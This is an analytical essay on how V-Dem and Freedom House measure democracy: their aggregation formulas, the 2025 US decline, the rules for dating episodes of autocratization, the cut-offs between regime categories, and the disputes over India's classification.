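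An index of gradual disempowerment would face the same choice between adding and multiplying. Kulveit and colleagues claim that the economy, culture and the state cannot be relied on to correct one another, which implies that human influence in one is a poor substitute for influence in another. If they are right, a plain average of the three would understate the danger.

### Adding checks on power

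V-Dem gets from the EDI to the LDI by adding the liberal component, which has three parts: legislative constraints on the executive, judicial constraints on the executive, and equality before the law with individual liberty. V-Dem treats the three as substitutes and takes their plain average. A country whose legislature had entirely stopped checking the government could therefore still score 0.67 on this component if it had perfect scores on the other two parts.

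With L for the liberal component, the formula is:

LDI = ¼ EDI^1.585 + ¼ L + ½ (EDI^1.585 × L)

As in the EDI, half the weight goes to adding and half to multiplying. The exponent looks like an empirical finding, but V-Dem derived it from a single chosen case. The researchers decided that a country with an EDI of 0.5, roughly the level at which countries tend to count as minimal electoral democracies, and a perfect liberal component should get an LDI of exactly 0.5. Writing x for the EDI term, this gives:

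¼ x + ¼ + ½ x = ½, so x = ⅓

The exponent therefore has to turn 0.5 into one third, which an exponent of 1.585 does. Without an exponent, the same country would have scored 0.625. If the researchers had wanted it to score 0.4, the exponent would have been about 2.3. Coppedge and colleagues say they arrived at the formula "tentatively", after long deliberation.

The liberal component has more effect on the LDI when elections are more democratic. A 0.1 drop in the liberal component lowers the LDI by about 0.07 when the EDI is 0.9, but by only about 0.03 when the EDI is 0.3. The researchers intended this because they think a country needs reasonably democratic elections before the quality of its checks and balances can add much.

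### The United States in 2025

In its statement on the new dataset, V-Dem reported that the EDI of the United States fell from 0.84 in 2024 to 0.74 in 2025, and its LDI fell from 0.75 to 0.57. The 68% interval for the 2025 LDI is 0.51 to 0.62. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 followed a larger one-year drop in the LDI. The largest drop, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion.

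These two indices are enough to work out the liberal component. For 2025, 0.74 raised to the power 1.585 is about 0.62, so the LDI formula becomes:

0.57 = 0.155 + 0.56 L, so L ≈ 0.74

The same calculation for 2024 gives about 0.89. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists a liberal component of 0.75 for 2025 in its country tables. Rounding in the two published indices could explain the small gap between that figure and the calculated value for 2025, since rounding alone allows anything from 0.72 to 0.76.

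The three parts of the liberal component tell the same story. The earlier values below come from 2023 or 2024, depending on the row:

| Part of the liberal component | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Equality before the law and individual liberty | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Plain average | 0.90 | 0.76 |

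More than half of the fall came from legislative constraints. The score for these constraints combines indicators such as whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice, which dropped from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025 on a scale from 0 to 4. Nord and colleagues interpret the new scores to mean that Congress is now unlikely to question or investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the executive.

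The EDI and the liberal component contributed about equally to the fall in the LDI. Either change alone would have lowered the LDI to about 0.65.

The drop in the American score is large compared with its uncertainty. V-Dem's statement gives no interval for 2024, but Latvia, which scored 0.75 in 2025, has a standard deviation of 0.053. If the American interval for 2024 was about as wide as Latvia's, it ran from roughly 0.70 to 0.80, well above the 2025 interval. The exact ranking is much less certain. The United States came 51st of 179 countries, but its interval covers the scores of countries ranked 42nd to 63rd.

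### Elections that nobody rescored

The fall could have been larger, because V-Dem's coders rate election-specific indicators, such as fraud, only in election years. The American scores on these indicators for 2025 therefore still describe the elections of November 2024, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. The clean elections component consists almost entirely of such indicators and did not change.

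The other components of the EDI changed by very different amounts. Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025, and freedom of association fell from 0.94 to 0.91 in the last year. The scores for suffrage and elected officials have not changed for more than fifty years. If both are at the maximum of 1, the EDI formula implies that the clean elections score was about 0.90.

That makes it possible to estimate how much the delay could matter. If coders had been able to rescore American elections in 2025 and had lowered clean elections from 0.90 to 0.70, a fall about as large as the one in expression, the EDI would have been about 0.65 instead of 0.74, and the LDI about 0.50 instead of 0.57. There is no evidence that they would have lowered the score, but some events of 2025 did bear on future elections. The Justice Department asked nearly every state for election records and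 voter lists, and sued the 24 that refused. Any effect on election quality cannot appear in these indicators until the November 2026 midterms.

Under such a schedule, a government can spend years changing the conditions for the next vote while the election indicators stay level. The index then records all the changes at once, so a gradual decline appears late and looks sudden. Recovery appears late for the same reason.

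### Freedom House's checklist

Freedom House reaches its scores with much simpler arithmetic. Its analysts answer 25 questions about each country and award 0 to 4 points for each, and the points add up to a total out of 100. Freedom House (2026) groups the questions as follows:

| Group | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral process | 3 | 12 |
| Political pluralism and participation | 4 | 16 |
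| Functioning of government | 3 | 12 |
| Freedom of expression and belief | 4 | 16 |
| Associational and organizational rights | 3 | 12 |
| Rule of law | 4 | 16 |
| Personal autonomy and individual rights | 4 | 16 |

The first three groups make up political rights, worth 40 points, and the other four make up civil liberties, worth 60. Analysts can also subtract up to 4 points if a government is deliberately changing the ethnic makeup of a territory. Each question comes with a list of prompts, which for free media cover direct and indirect censorship, self-censorship, libel laws and selective government advertising. Like V-Dem, the index gives more weight to practice than to written law.

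For Freedom House's 2026 edition, 134 analysts drafted reports and proposed scores, then defended the scores at regional review meetings with staff and a panel drawn from 28 expert advisers. Participants aim for consensus, but staff make the final decisions. The meetings can reveal that an analyst is too strict or too lenient, whereas V-Dem relies on its statistical model to detect this. But the published score is a single number with no uncertainty interval, so readers cannot tell whether a 2 was unanimous or followed a long argument.

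Freedom House's analysts start from the previous edition's score and typically change it only when an event during the year justifies it, such as a crackdown on the media or a country's first free election. Freedom House says it also "occasionally" registers gradual changes without such an event.

This rule keeps scores from changing just because a new analyst has different standards, which is the problem V-Dem has with a raw average. But it can also hide gradual decline, the hardest kind to see. If every year brings a few minor restrictions, none serious enough to justify taking away a point, the score can stay level for a long time while conditions get worse. Slow decline can still show up in the scores, though. Democracy Without Borders, citing the 2026 edition, notes that the United States lost 12 points over twenty years.

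The United States lost three of those points in 2025, falling from 84 to 81, according to its entry in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026). It scored 32 of 40 for political rights and 49 of 60 for civil liberties. Freedom House says no other country in its Free category had a larger decline. The score was also the lowest for the United States since the 100-point scale began in 2002, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026).

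The United States received full marks for its presidential and congressional elections, but only 2 of 4 on whether elected officials determine government policy. The entry cites a 43-day government shutdown, a House of Representatives that held few votes, and a president who issued more than 220 executive orders and withheld money that Congress had appropriated. The country got 11 of 12 points for its electoral process, 14 of 16 for pluralism, and 7 of 12 for the functioning of government.

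### What a total hides

In an additive total, losing a point on one question has the same effect whatever the scores on the others. A country with no freedom of expression or belief could score zero on all four questions in that group and still reach 84 points with full marks elsewhere, the same total the United States received for 2024. On V-Dem's EDI, a country with zero for expression and perfect scores on the other four components would get 0.375, because the product of the components would be zero. The example is extreme, and analysts would surely take points off elsewhere, since an opposition cannot campaign properly if it cannot speak. But they would have to do so question by question, because adding the scores gives no extra weight to a very low one.

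Freedom House makes one exception by usually capping the score for whether elected officials determine policy at the average score for the elections that put them in office. If a president's election earns 1 point and the legislature's earns 2, the policy question can usually earn at most 1.5, however firmly those officials control policy. This cap applies the reasoning behind V-Dem's product to a single question.

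A total can also stay the same while its components change. A country that loses a point for judicial independence and gains one for property rights ends the year with the same total. Readers can find such changes in Freedom House's country entries, which list the score for each question, but not in the headline figure.

V-Dem's formula can also give the same score to countries with different strengths and weaknesses. Papua New Guinea and Paraguay both scored 0.38 on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) in 2025. Papua New Guinea had weak electoral democracy (0.47) and fairly strong checks on power (0.78), while Paraguay scored 0.58 and 0.59. Someone who wanted to strengthen democracy would need to start with different reforms in each country.

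In 2025, the United States' Freedom House total fell by less than 4% while its LDI fell by 24%, partly because V-Dem multiplies component scores as well as averaging them. Using the component scores estimated above, the weighted average inside the EDI fell by about 0.05, while the product fell by about 0.15. A plain average of that weighted average and the liberal component would have fallen by a little under 0.10, about half of the published fall in the LDI.

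The choice of questions explains some of the remaining difference between the V-Dem and Freedom House scores. The power of the legislature over the executive makes up a third of V-Dem's liberal component. At Freedom House, executive dominance over the legislature is one of eight prompts under a single question worth 4 points, although a weak Congress could also lower the score on questions about corruption or transparency. Much of the Freedom House total concerns matters such as religious practice, property and family life, which a struggle between a president and Congress may not affect. Freedom House's benchmark rule may also have kept its score higher. Separately, some critics suspect that V-Dem's coders were too harsh.

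South Africa and the United States have the same Freedom House total and the same score on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, 0.74. But South Africa scores 0.86 on the liberal component and the United States 0.75, so South Africa's Liberal Democracy Index is higher, at 0.63 compared with 0.57. Whether the two countries are equally democratic depends on how much weight checks on the executive deserve, which no statistical method can settle.

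### Averaging the world

The same issue returns when researchers combine countries into a world average. Nord and colleagues calculate the average LDI in four ways, and each gives a different answer to how far democracy has fallen:

| Weighting | Peak | Fall from the peak by 2025 | The 2025 level in historical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Back to 1995 |
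| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Back to 1978 |
| By territory | Not stated | Not stated | Back to 1989 |
| By size of the economy | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

All four averages use the same country scores. The first, the country average, counts Timor-Leste as much as India, so it describes the typical government. The population-weighted average describes the conditions of the typical person, and it has fallen further because several very populous countries have become less democratic. In East Asia and the Pacific, for example, the country average has hardly moved since the mid-2000s, but the population-weighted average has fallen because Indonesia and the Philippines declined while small states such as Fiji and Timor-Leste improved.

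The choice of weights can strongly affect how much one country's decline changes the world average. The 0.18 fall in the United States' score lowers the average by 0.001 if all 179 countries count equally. If countries are weighted by population, it lowers the average by nearly 0.008, because the United States has about 4% of the world's population.

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators object to the emphasis on population weighting in Nord and colleagues' report. In a commentary printed in the report, they stand by the data but argue that a few very large countries may be driving much of the reported trend, and that some of the conclusions about global decline are overstated. They prefer to weight each country equally and to look at the parts of the index separately. They find that the equally weighted world average of the LDI fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 between 2024 and 2025,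 and that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in score.

Their objection is strongest against using the population-weighted average to show that decline is widespread, which it cannot do. An average that counts every country equally has the opposite weakness, since it could stay level while billions of people lost political rights. "Back to 1978" and "back to 1995" are both correct, but the first describes the average person and the second describes the average country. The population-weighted average also falls when autocracies' populations grow faster than those of democracies, even if no government has changed anything.

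## Dating the start and end of a gradual decline

Yearly scores show how democratic a country was in a given year, but not when a decline began or whether it has ended. A country that slips from 0.82 to 0.71 over five years has no obvious turning point. Listing the countries in decline, or comparing how fast they fell, therefore requires a rule for identifying episodes, which are dated periods of sustained change large enough to count.

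Maerz and colleagues described V-Dem's rule, Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT), in the *Journal of Peace Research* in 2024. V-Dem's yearly reports have used it since the 2024 edition to classify countries as autocratizing or democratizing. ERT detects changes in the EDI, but the reports mostly show the size of each change on the LDI.

### The rule in four steps

Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020), in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, give the exact numbers. For a decline, the rule works like this:

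1. A possible episode opens in the first year in which the EDI falls by at least 0.01.
2. The episode counts only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10.
3. The episode is over once the EDI rises by at least 0.03 in a single year, rises by at least 0.10 over a period of up to five years, or goes five years without another fall of at least 0.01. A transition to democracy also ends it.
4. The start date is the year of the first fall. The end date is the year of the last fall of at least 0.01 before the episode stopped.

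The same rule with the signs reversed identifies democratization.

Step 2 is meant to exclude small fluctuations, which may come from uncertainty in the scores. The five years in step 3 match the typical time between elections, according to V-Dem Institute's *get_eps*, the documentation for the software that finds the episodes. In most countries, coders will therefore have rated at least one new election before a stalled decline counts as finished. According to the same documentation, changing the five years could greatly change which episodes appear.

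When Edgell and colleagues applied the rule to version 10 of the V-Dem data, no decline ended because of the slow rise of 0.10 in step 3. A country that recovers that much within five years will usually gain 0.03 in at least one year, which already ends the decline.

Nord and colleagues mention "a couple of smaller methodological adjustments" in the 2026 release but don't describe them. Their summary still gives 0.01 and 0.1 as the two main thresholds, and the June 2025 software documentation has the same five default values as the 2020 codebook. The examples below use those defaults.

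### A decline that takes five years to count

Suppose a country has these scores:

| Year | EDI | Change | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.82 | | |
| 2021 | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2022 | 0.77 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2023 | 0.75 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| 2024 | 0.73 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| 2025 | 0.71 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

The fall in 2021 starts a possible episode. By 2024 the country has declined four years in a row, but the total decline is only 0.09, so it is not yet on the list. It joins in 2025, its fifth year of decline, and ERT then dates the start to 2021. If V-Dem publishes each year's data the following March, as it did for 2025, readers would not learn until March 2026 that an episode had been under way since 2021.

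The end of an episode can take just as long to establish. If the score stayed at 0.71 from 2026 to 2030, the country would remain on the list until the March 2031 release, which would date the end to 2025. A strong recovery would make the end clear much sooner. If the score rose to 0.75 in 2026, the next release would mark the decline as finished, also with 2025 as its last year. Hungary could follow that course, since its government changed in April 2026, after the period covered by its latest scores.

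### Earlier warnings and false alarms

A lower threshold in step 2 would give an earlier warning, but it could also list a country that soon starts to recover. A second invented country falls just as fast at first and then does so: 0.82, 0.80, 0.77, 0.78, 0.79, 0.80. The table shows when each country would join the list under different thresholds.

| Total fall required | Continuing decline | Brief dip |
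|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2022 | 2022 |
| 0.06 | 2023 | Never |
| 0.08 | 2024 | Never |
| 0.10 | 2025 | Never |
| 0.12 | 2026, if the score falls by another 0.02 | Never |

The two countries have identical scores in 2022, so any threshold that flagged one at that point would also have flagged the other. A threshold of 0.06 looks ideal here only because the dip happened to stop at 0.05. V-Dem chose to wait for larger changes. Nord and colleagues call the method "conservative" and defend its high thresholds as protection against false positives.

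All five thresholds give 2021 as the start of the continuing decline, because the start date depends on step 1, while step 2 affects only how soon V-Dem can announce an episode. If step 1 required a fall of 0.025 to open an episode, the fall of 0.02 in 2021 would be too small and the count would begin in 2022. The total fall from then until 2025 would be only 0.09, so the country would not be on the list.

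A lower opening threshold can move the start date back by several years. Suppose the country had also lost 0.008 a year from 2016 to 2020, falling from 0.86 to 0.82. ERT would not count those five years, because no annual drop reached 0.01. With an opening threshold of 0.005, the episode would start in 2016 instead of 2021 and would join the list in 2023 instead of 2025.

For very slow declines, the opening threshold determines whether an episode is recorded at all. A country that loses 0.011 a year joins the list in its tenth year, but one that loses 0.009 a year never does, even after twenty years and a total loss of 0.18. Judging from this arithmetic, the same rule could miss gradual disempowerment, which people expect to be slow. A smaller opening threshold would help only if the scores were precise enough to support it.

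The rule can also join two separate declines. In the country with the brief dip, the possible episode is still open in 2025 because the score has not risen by 0.03 in any year and only three years have passed without a fall. For democratization, the code in the V-Dem Institute's *R/get_eps.R* calculates total change as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the possible episode. If it treats declines the same way, a fall from 0.80 to 0.71 in 2026 would create an episode that starts in 2021 and totals 0.11, even though most of the loss happened in 2026.

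Researchers can test how much such choices matter in the real data by using an app offered on the project's software page, V-Dem Institute's *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)*. The app lets them change the thresholds and see which episodes appear or disappear.

### Start dates and causes

ERT dates the start of Hungary's decline to 2010, the political turning point when Orbán took office. It dates the start of India's decline to 2009, five years before Narendra Modi became prime minister. For the United States, it gives 2024, when the LDI fell by 0.04, before Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025.

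Under the rule, a decline starts with the first in a continuing series of falls, regardless of who was in power. A small early fall may be part of the same process as the larger ones that follow, or it may have a different cause. Evidence about the country itself is needed to tell which.

The start date also affects comparisons of speed. Nord and colleagues write that a decline as large as the American one took Orbán more than four years and Modi about a decade. They count from the start of the episode, so about half of the decade they count for India came before Modi took office. The comparison still shows that the American score fell unusually fast, but it is a poor measure of how quickly Modi himself weakened Indian democracy.

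### Forty-four countries and a revised past

Nord and colleagues count 44 autocratizing countries in 2025. The previous report had 45; since then 11 have left the list and 10 have joined. Their tables give the last year before each decline, so the first year of decline is one year later:

| New on the list | First year of decline | 2025 was its |
|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 2013 | 13th year |
| Cambodia | 2016 | 10th year |
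| Togo | 2017 | 9th year |
| United Kingdom | 2021 | 5th year |
| Italy | 2022 | 4th year |
| Madagascar, Slovakia, Slovenia | 2023 | 3rd year |
| Kuwait, United States | 2024 | 2nd year |

The most abrupt declines took two years to reach the list, while slow ones took up to thirteen. Cambodia's scores fell only marginally from year to year, so the falls took a decade to add up to an episode. Revisions may explain part of the delay in some cases, since a country can also join the list when a new release changes its older scores.

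Back-dating also changes the totals for earlier years. With their new start dates, Croatia, Cambodia, Togo and the United Kingdom count as in decline in 2021, so this release added four countries to that year's total. Nord and colleagues now put the 2021 total at 50, the highest on record, and confirm that later data raised it.

The latest years in a chart of these totals are therefore provisional. A fall from 50 countries in 2021 to 44 in 2025 could mean that the worldwide trend has reversed, or that several slow declines are under way but have not yet reached 0.10. Nord and colleagues mention the first possibility but warn against concluding too much from the drop, partly because the 2025 figure may still rise.

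A country can also count as "autocratizing in 2025" without its score falling that year. Greece is on the list although its decline seems to have paused for two years, and Romania is on it despite a small rise in its LDI. Both remain because neither has had a large enough rise or five years without a fall, either of which would end the episode. This explains how 44 countries can be autocratizing in a year when hardly any country's LDI changed significantly.

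### When "finished" means that autocracy has settled in

An episode ends when the score stops falling, whatever level it has reached. The episodes in Russia and Türkiye have both ended, and Nord and colleagues explain that this is because autocratization succeeded and left a stable autocracy in place. A government that has already subdued the courts, the press and the opposition can keep its score steady by changing nothing. A lower score also leaves less room for another fall of 0.10, and a country with an EDI below 0.10 could not have a new episode of decline.

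The 11 countries that left the list in 2025 had very different outcomes:

| What happened | Countries |
|---|---|
| The decline stopped and conditions improved | Gabon, Lebanon, Mauritius, South Korea |
| The decline stalled at a lower level | Bangladesh, Comoros, Guyana, Mongolia, Tanzania |
| The scores hover around the ERT thresholds | Sierra Leone, Sudan |

Comoros shows that a country can leave the list under the five-year rule without improving. Its score last fell in 2020 and has been stable since 2021, so the 2025 data completed five years without another fall.

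Bangladesh's episode now has an end date of 2021, but its score fell again in 2025, the year Nord and colleagues report that it became a closed autocracy, their lowest category. A new episode requires a decline of 0.10, not counting losses from the earlier one. A country can therefore leave the list of autocratizers as conditions get worse.

The report gives no end date for Sierra Leone and Sudan and lists them as watchlist cases instead. For countries this close to a threshold, a slight revision of past scores can change whether an episode is recorded.

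The ERT dataset records why an episode stopped separately from what it led to. In Edgell and colleagues' codebook, an episode that stopped because nothing changed for five years might have the outcome "democratic breakdown" or "regressed autocracy", which is a further decline in a country that was already autocratic. Users need both entries because the end date alone doesn't distinguish a country that recovered from one that had little democracy left to lose.

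The ending rule also makes it hard to estimate how likely a declining democracy is to survive. Of the 44 countries now autocratizing, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to autocratize is more likely to break down than to survive. But these figures leave out every finished episode, including recoveries such as South Korea's and breakdowns such as Türkiye's. The true odds could be better or worse. Estimating them would require following every decline that began in a given period to its outcome.

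### The watchlist

To make up for some of the delay, V-Dem publishes a watchlist of countries close to entering an episode alongside its main list. For 2026, according to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels*, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Namibia, Portugal and Vanuatu are at risk of democratic erosion. Russia, Sierra Leone and Sudan may become more autocratic, while Chad, Gabon and South Korea may be about to democratize. Russia's inclusion shows that a country can decline again after an episode has ended.

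The previous watchlist has a mixed record. It included four of the ten countries that became autocratizers this year: Madagascar, Slovakia, Slovenia and Togo. Croatia and Italy were "near misses", which had come at least halfway to the threshold. Nord and colleagues mention no earlier warning for the other four. A warning would have been difficult for Kuwait and the United States, whose scores fell steeply in a short time. The apparent lack of a warning for Cambodia is more surprising, because its score fell in small steps over a decade, and a watchlist ought to pick up that kind of decline.

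These figures show how many new declines the watchlist caught, but judging it also requires the number of false alarms. A list of half the world's countries would miss very few declines but be of little use.

For a gradual loss, publishing a watchlist alongside the main list is still better than lowering the threshold on a single list. Users who risk little by acting on weak evidence, such as election monitors deciding where to send observers, can use the watchlist, while those who need to be more certain that a decline is real can wait for the main list.

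### Two other ways to date a decline

Before 2024, V-Dem's reports compared a country's latest score with its score ten years earlier. The 2026 report still does this for individual aspects of democracy, such as freedom of association. An aspect counts as declining if its score is at least 0.05 lower than in 2015 and the uncertainty intervals for the two years do not overlap.

A ten-year comparison gives no start date, and it can miss a decline that follows a period of progress. If a country rose from 0.60 in 2015 to 0.80 in 2020 and then fell to 0.65 in 2025, the comparison would show a gain of 0.05, while ERT would record a loss of 0.15 since 2020. In 20 of the 44 current cases, the decline began within five years of a period of democratization. Nord and colleagues call such reversals "bell-turns".

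The older method also still shows a decline long after it has stopped. If a country lost 0.15 between 2016 and 2018 and then stayed level, its score in 2027 would still be lower than ten years earlier. Türkiye's score, for example, is still well below its level of ten years ago, although ERT marks its episode as finished.

However, the older method is better at detecting some slow changes. The country that loses 0.009 a year never enters an ERT episode, but after six years its score is 0.054 lower. A ten-year comparison with a threshold of 0.05 would detect this decline if the intervals were narrow enough. Each method misses something the other finds, so someone tracking a gradual loss has good reason to use both.

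Another approach is to record events instead of scores. The Democratic Erosion Event Database lists individual incidents in which democracy weakened. Democratic Erosion (2019) describes the third version, which covers 1,772 events in 98 countries between 2000 and 2018 and also includes attempts by the state to prevent backsliding.

Each event has a date, so researchers don't have to wait for small changes in a score to add up. An event database also records what happened, which an EDI of 0.77 does not. But researchers still have to decide how many events mark the start of a decline, and whether removing a senior judge should count for more than restricting a newspaper. As Hungary's constitutional amendments showed, similar legal acts can weaken checks on power in one year and restore them in another.

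Event totals also depend on how thoroughly people search. The previous version of the database had 823 events in 66 countries, about 12 per country, while the third has about 18 per country. Between the two versions, Democratic Erosion added years, added event categories and tightened its sourcing rules, so the higher figure is not evidence that democracy was eroding faster. An event database is better used alongside an index. The index can show that a score started to fall in 2021, and the events can help researchers work out why.

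### Counting waves

Once each decline has a start and end date, researchers can count how many are under way each year and look for worldwide waves. V-Dem's researchers describe the present period as a "third wave of autocratization". Svend-Erik Skaaning questioned how they define and measure such waves in a 2020 note in the journal *Democratization*. Boese, Lindberg and Lührmann defended the idea of a third wave in a 2021 reply.

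The dates depend heavily on how a wave of decline is defined. In Nord and colleagues' data, the number of autocratizing countries began to grow between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s, overtook the number of democratizing countries in 2012, and peaked in 2021. If a wave is a period in which the number of declining countries grows, this one began around the turn of the century and may have ended in 2021. If it is a period in which declines outnumber improvements, it began in 2012 and continues, with 44 countries declining and 18 improving. Both definitions support the claim that decline has been the dominant trend since the early 2010s.

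A yearly count of ongoing episodes also depends on how long they last. If four countries started to decline every year, 12 declines would be under way at any time if each lasted three years, and 40 if each lasted ten. Nord and colleagues describe recent declines as typically slow, often spanning years or even decades, so part of the record total could reflect longer declines than in earlier waves rather than more frequent ones.

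Counting each episode once avoids this problem. In a 2026 article that Nord and colleagues summarize, Lindberg finds 105 episodes of autocratization in 75 countries over the past 25 years, or about four new ones a year. He concludes that the current wave is worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude. Including length as part of the harm is reasonable, since people who live through a ten-year decline are affected for all ten years. But a wave can last longer without more countries starting to decline each year, and the only way to tell whether more are is to count new episodes.

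## Cut-offs between categories and who decides them

Most people encounter democracy indices through labels such as "electoral autocracy" or "Partly Free". Newspapers are more likely to report that a country has moved into one of these categories than that its score fell by 0.04. Someone has to choose the scores at which one category ends and the next begins.

### Four kinds of regime

Nord and colleagues sort countries with a scheme called Regimes of the World, which three researchers at the V-Dem Institute, including Staffan Lindberg, published in 2018. It has four categories:

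| Category | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Meets every condition for an electoral democracy, has a liberal component above 0.8, and scores above 3 out of 4 on access to justice for men, access to justice for women, and transparent laws with predictable enforcement |
| Electoral democracy | Has an EDI above 0.5 and scores above 2 out of 4 on whether elections are free and fair and on whether they are multiparty in practice |
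| Electoral autocracy | Fails at least one condition for an electoral democracy, but holds elections for the legislature and the chief executive that score above 1 out of 4 on the multiparty question |
| Closed autocracy | Lacks multiparty elections for the legislature, the chief executive or both |

In 2025 the 87 countries classified as democracies were the 87 with the highest EDI scores, so the two election conditions excluded no country that met the EDI cut-off.

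The other two cut-offs follow the overall scores less closely. Portugal has a higher LDI than Italy (0.72 against 0.64), but Italy counts as a liberal democracy and Portugal as an electoral one. Their liberal components are equal, at 0.87, so Portugal must fall short on access to justice or predictable enforcement. Jordan's LDI of 0.27 is slightly above India's 0.26, but Jordan is a closed autocracy because its most powerful politician is a king who never stands for election.

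Our World in Data uses V-Dem's data but labels a country a closed autocracy in any year when regular legislative elections are not on course, including years when a government has postponed them. V-Dem classifies the country as an electoral autocracy in some of those years.

### Free, Partly Free and Not Free

Freedom House starts from its separate scores for political rights and civil liberties. It divides each into seven bands, which older editions numbered from 1 (best) to 7 (worst):

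| Band | Political rights (of 40) | Civil liberties (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–40 | 53–60 |
| 2 | 30–35 | 44–52 |
| 3 | 24–29 | 35–43 |
| 4 | 18–23 | 26–34 |
| 5 | 12–17 | 17–25 |
| 6 | 6–11 | 8–16 |
| 7 | 0–5 | 0–7 |

A country is Free if its two bands average 2.5 or less, Partly Free if they average 3 to 5, and Not Free if they average 5.5 or more. The United States, with 32 and 49 points, is in band 2 on both and would have to lose at least nine more points to become Partly Free.

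India became Partly Free in the 2021 edition. Its civil liberties score fell from 37 to 33, which moved it from band 3 to band 4. Its political rights score stayed at 34, in band 2, so the average of the two bands rose from 2.5 to 3. A loss of two points instead of four would have left India Free. India is so populous that the change halved the share of the world's population living in Free countries, according to *Why India’s Democracy Is Dying*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*.

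### How many countries are near a line

Nord and colleagues mark countries whose uncertainty intervals reach into the next category. A minus sign means that a country could belong one category lower, and a plus sign that it could belong one higher. Counting the signs in their table gives:

| Line | Marked countries above it | Marked countries below it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal or electoral democracy | 9 | 10 |
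| Democracy or autocracy | 13 | 8 |
| Electoral or closed autocracy | 1 | 3 |

In total, 44 of 179 countries, or about one in four, have an uncertain label. (This is a different list from the 44 countries in decline.) Nigeria and Malaysia are classified as democracies, while Zambia and Bosnia and Herzegovina are classified as autocracies, although all four have an EDI of 0.50 after rounding.

Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, but say the number of democracies could be between 74 and 95. The ends of that range are unlikely, because all the doubtful cases on one side would have to be misclassified. If each country's error is independent and follows a bell curve, the published EDI scores and standard deviations imply about 86 democracies, with a 68% interval of roughly 84 to 89. Autocracies would then very probably be in the majority.

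But coders may share errors. If they were all slightly too strict, and every EDI score should be 0.02 higher, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Zambia and Benin would cross the cut-off of 0.50. If they also met the election conditions, there would be at least 90 democracies and at most 89 autocracies. Lowering the cut-off to 0.48 would have the same effect.

Changes of category are even less certain than the totals. According to Democracy Without Borders, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia fell from democracy to autocracy in the 2026 report, while Guyana, Mongolia and Nigeria moved from autocracy to democracy. All six carry a plus or minus sign. Nigeria's change is odd because the 2025 report had already listed it as a democracy. The 2026 report must have lowered Nigeria's 2024 estimate enough to make it an autocracy that year, so its classification as a democracy in 2025 counted as a change.

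### The United States loses a label

The United States is an electoral democracy with a plus sign. Its EDI of 0.74 is far above 0.5, so it clearly counts as a democracy under these rules. But its liberal component fell to 0.75, below the cut-off of 0.8. With a standard deviation of 0.06, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the true value is above 0.8. The country would also have to meet the other three conditions to count as a liberal democracy.

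The summary of Nord and colleagues' report leaves out this uncertainty and states that the United States has lost its "long-term status as a liberal democracy". This reclassification accounts for most of the fall in the share of people in Western Europe and North America living in liberal democracies, from 82% in 2024 to 42% in 2025.

Some readers took the label to mean more than the score supports. In Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), Kash Radocha wrote that the United States "has lost its liberal components" and that liberal democracy there had "indeed vanished". A liberal component of 0.75 means that courts, legislators and legal protections have weakened but not disappeared. She also described the country as slipping toward the "democratic grey zone", but Nord and colleagues use that term for countries that might be autocracies, and the plus sign points away from autocracy.

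The United States had also kept its "liberal democracy" label throughout Donald Trump's first term, even though its LDI fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Someone who followed only the labels would have seen no change in those four years and then a sudden one in 2025.

### India as an electoral autocracy

V-Dem's 2021 report moved India into the category of electoral autocracies, based partly on its censorship score. The Wire, an Indian news site, quoted the report as saying that this score fell from 3.5 out of 4 before Narendra Modi became prime minister to close to 1.5 by 2020, which meant that censorship was becoming routine.

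India's move into electoral autocracy is more certain than its date. The Wire (2025) reported that V-Dem's 2025 edition dates the move to 2017 but lists the classification as uncertain from 2015 to 2018. By 2025 India's EDI was 0.38, with an interval from about 0.33 to 0.43, and its label had no plus or minus sign to mark it as uncertain.

The Indian government rejected such findings. In March 2021, after Freedom House downgraded India, Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar objected to "the dichotomy of democracy and autocracy" and called it hypocrisy, according to Scroll.in's *India among the ‘worst autocratisers’ in the last 10 years*. In private, the government took the rankings more seriously. openDemocracy reported that the government had spent the preceding year tracking and trying to counter them, and that a senior adviser in the Finance Ministry had prepared a document on the subject. *On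 global indices measuring democracy* (Kalia, 2024) reported that by 2024 the government planned to publish its own democracy index. The government would have a conflict of interest if it had any say over India's score.

Jaishankar's complaint about a dichotomy has some merit, because the electoral autocracy category includes both Bosnia and Herzegovina, with an EDI of 0.50, and Russia, with 0.17. India is in the same category, though its score is closer to Bosnia's than to Russia's. But for India to count as a democracy, the cut-off would have to drop below 0.38, and on the EDI condition alone 18 other countries would then count as democracies too, including Singapore, Thailand and Georgia.

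A commentary in The Quint also objected that the label may be "somewhat sweeping and overly harsh", partly because the Supreme Court does not always side with the government. This is a reasonable objection to the word "autocracy", which suggests a ruler whom no institution can resist. But it is a weak argument against the classification, because V-Dem counts judicial constraints in the liberal component, so even a perfectly independent court would not directly raise India's EDI.

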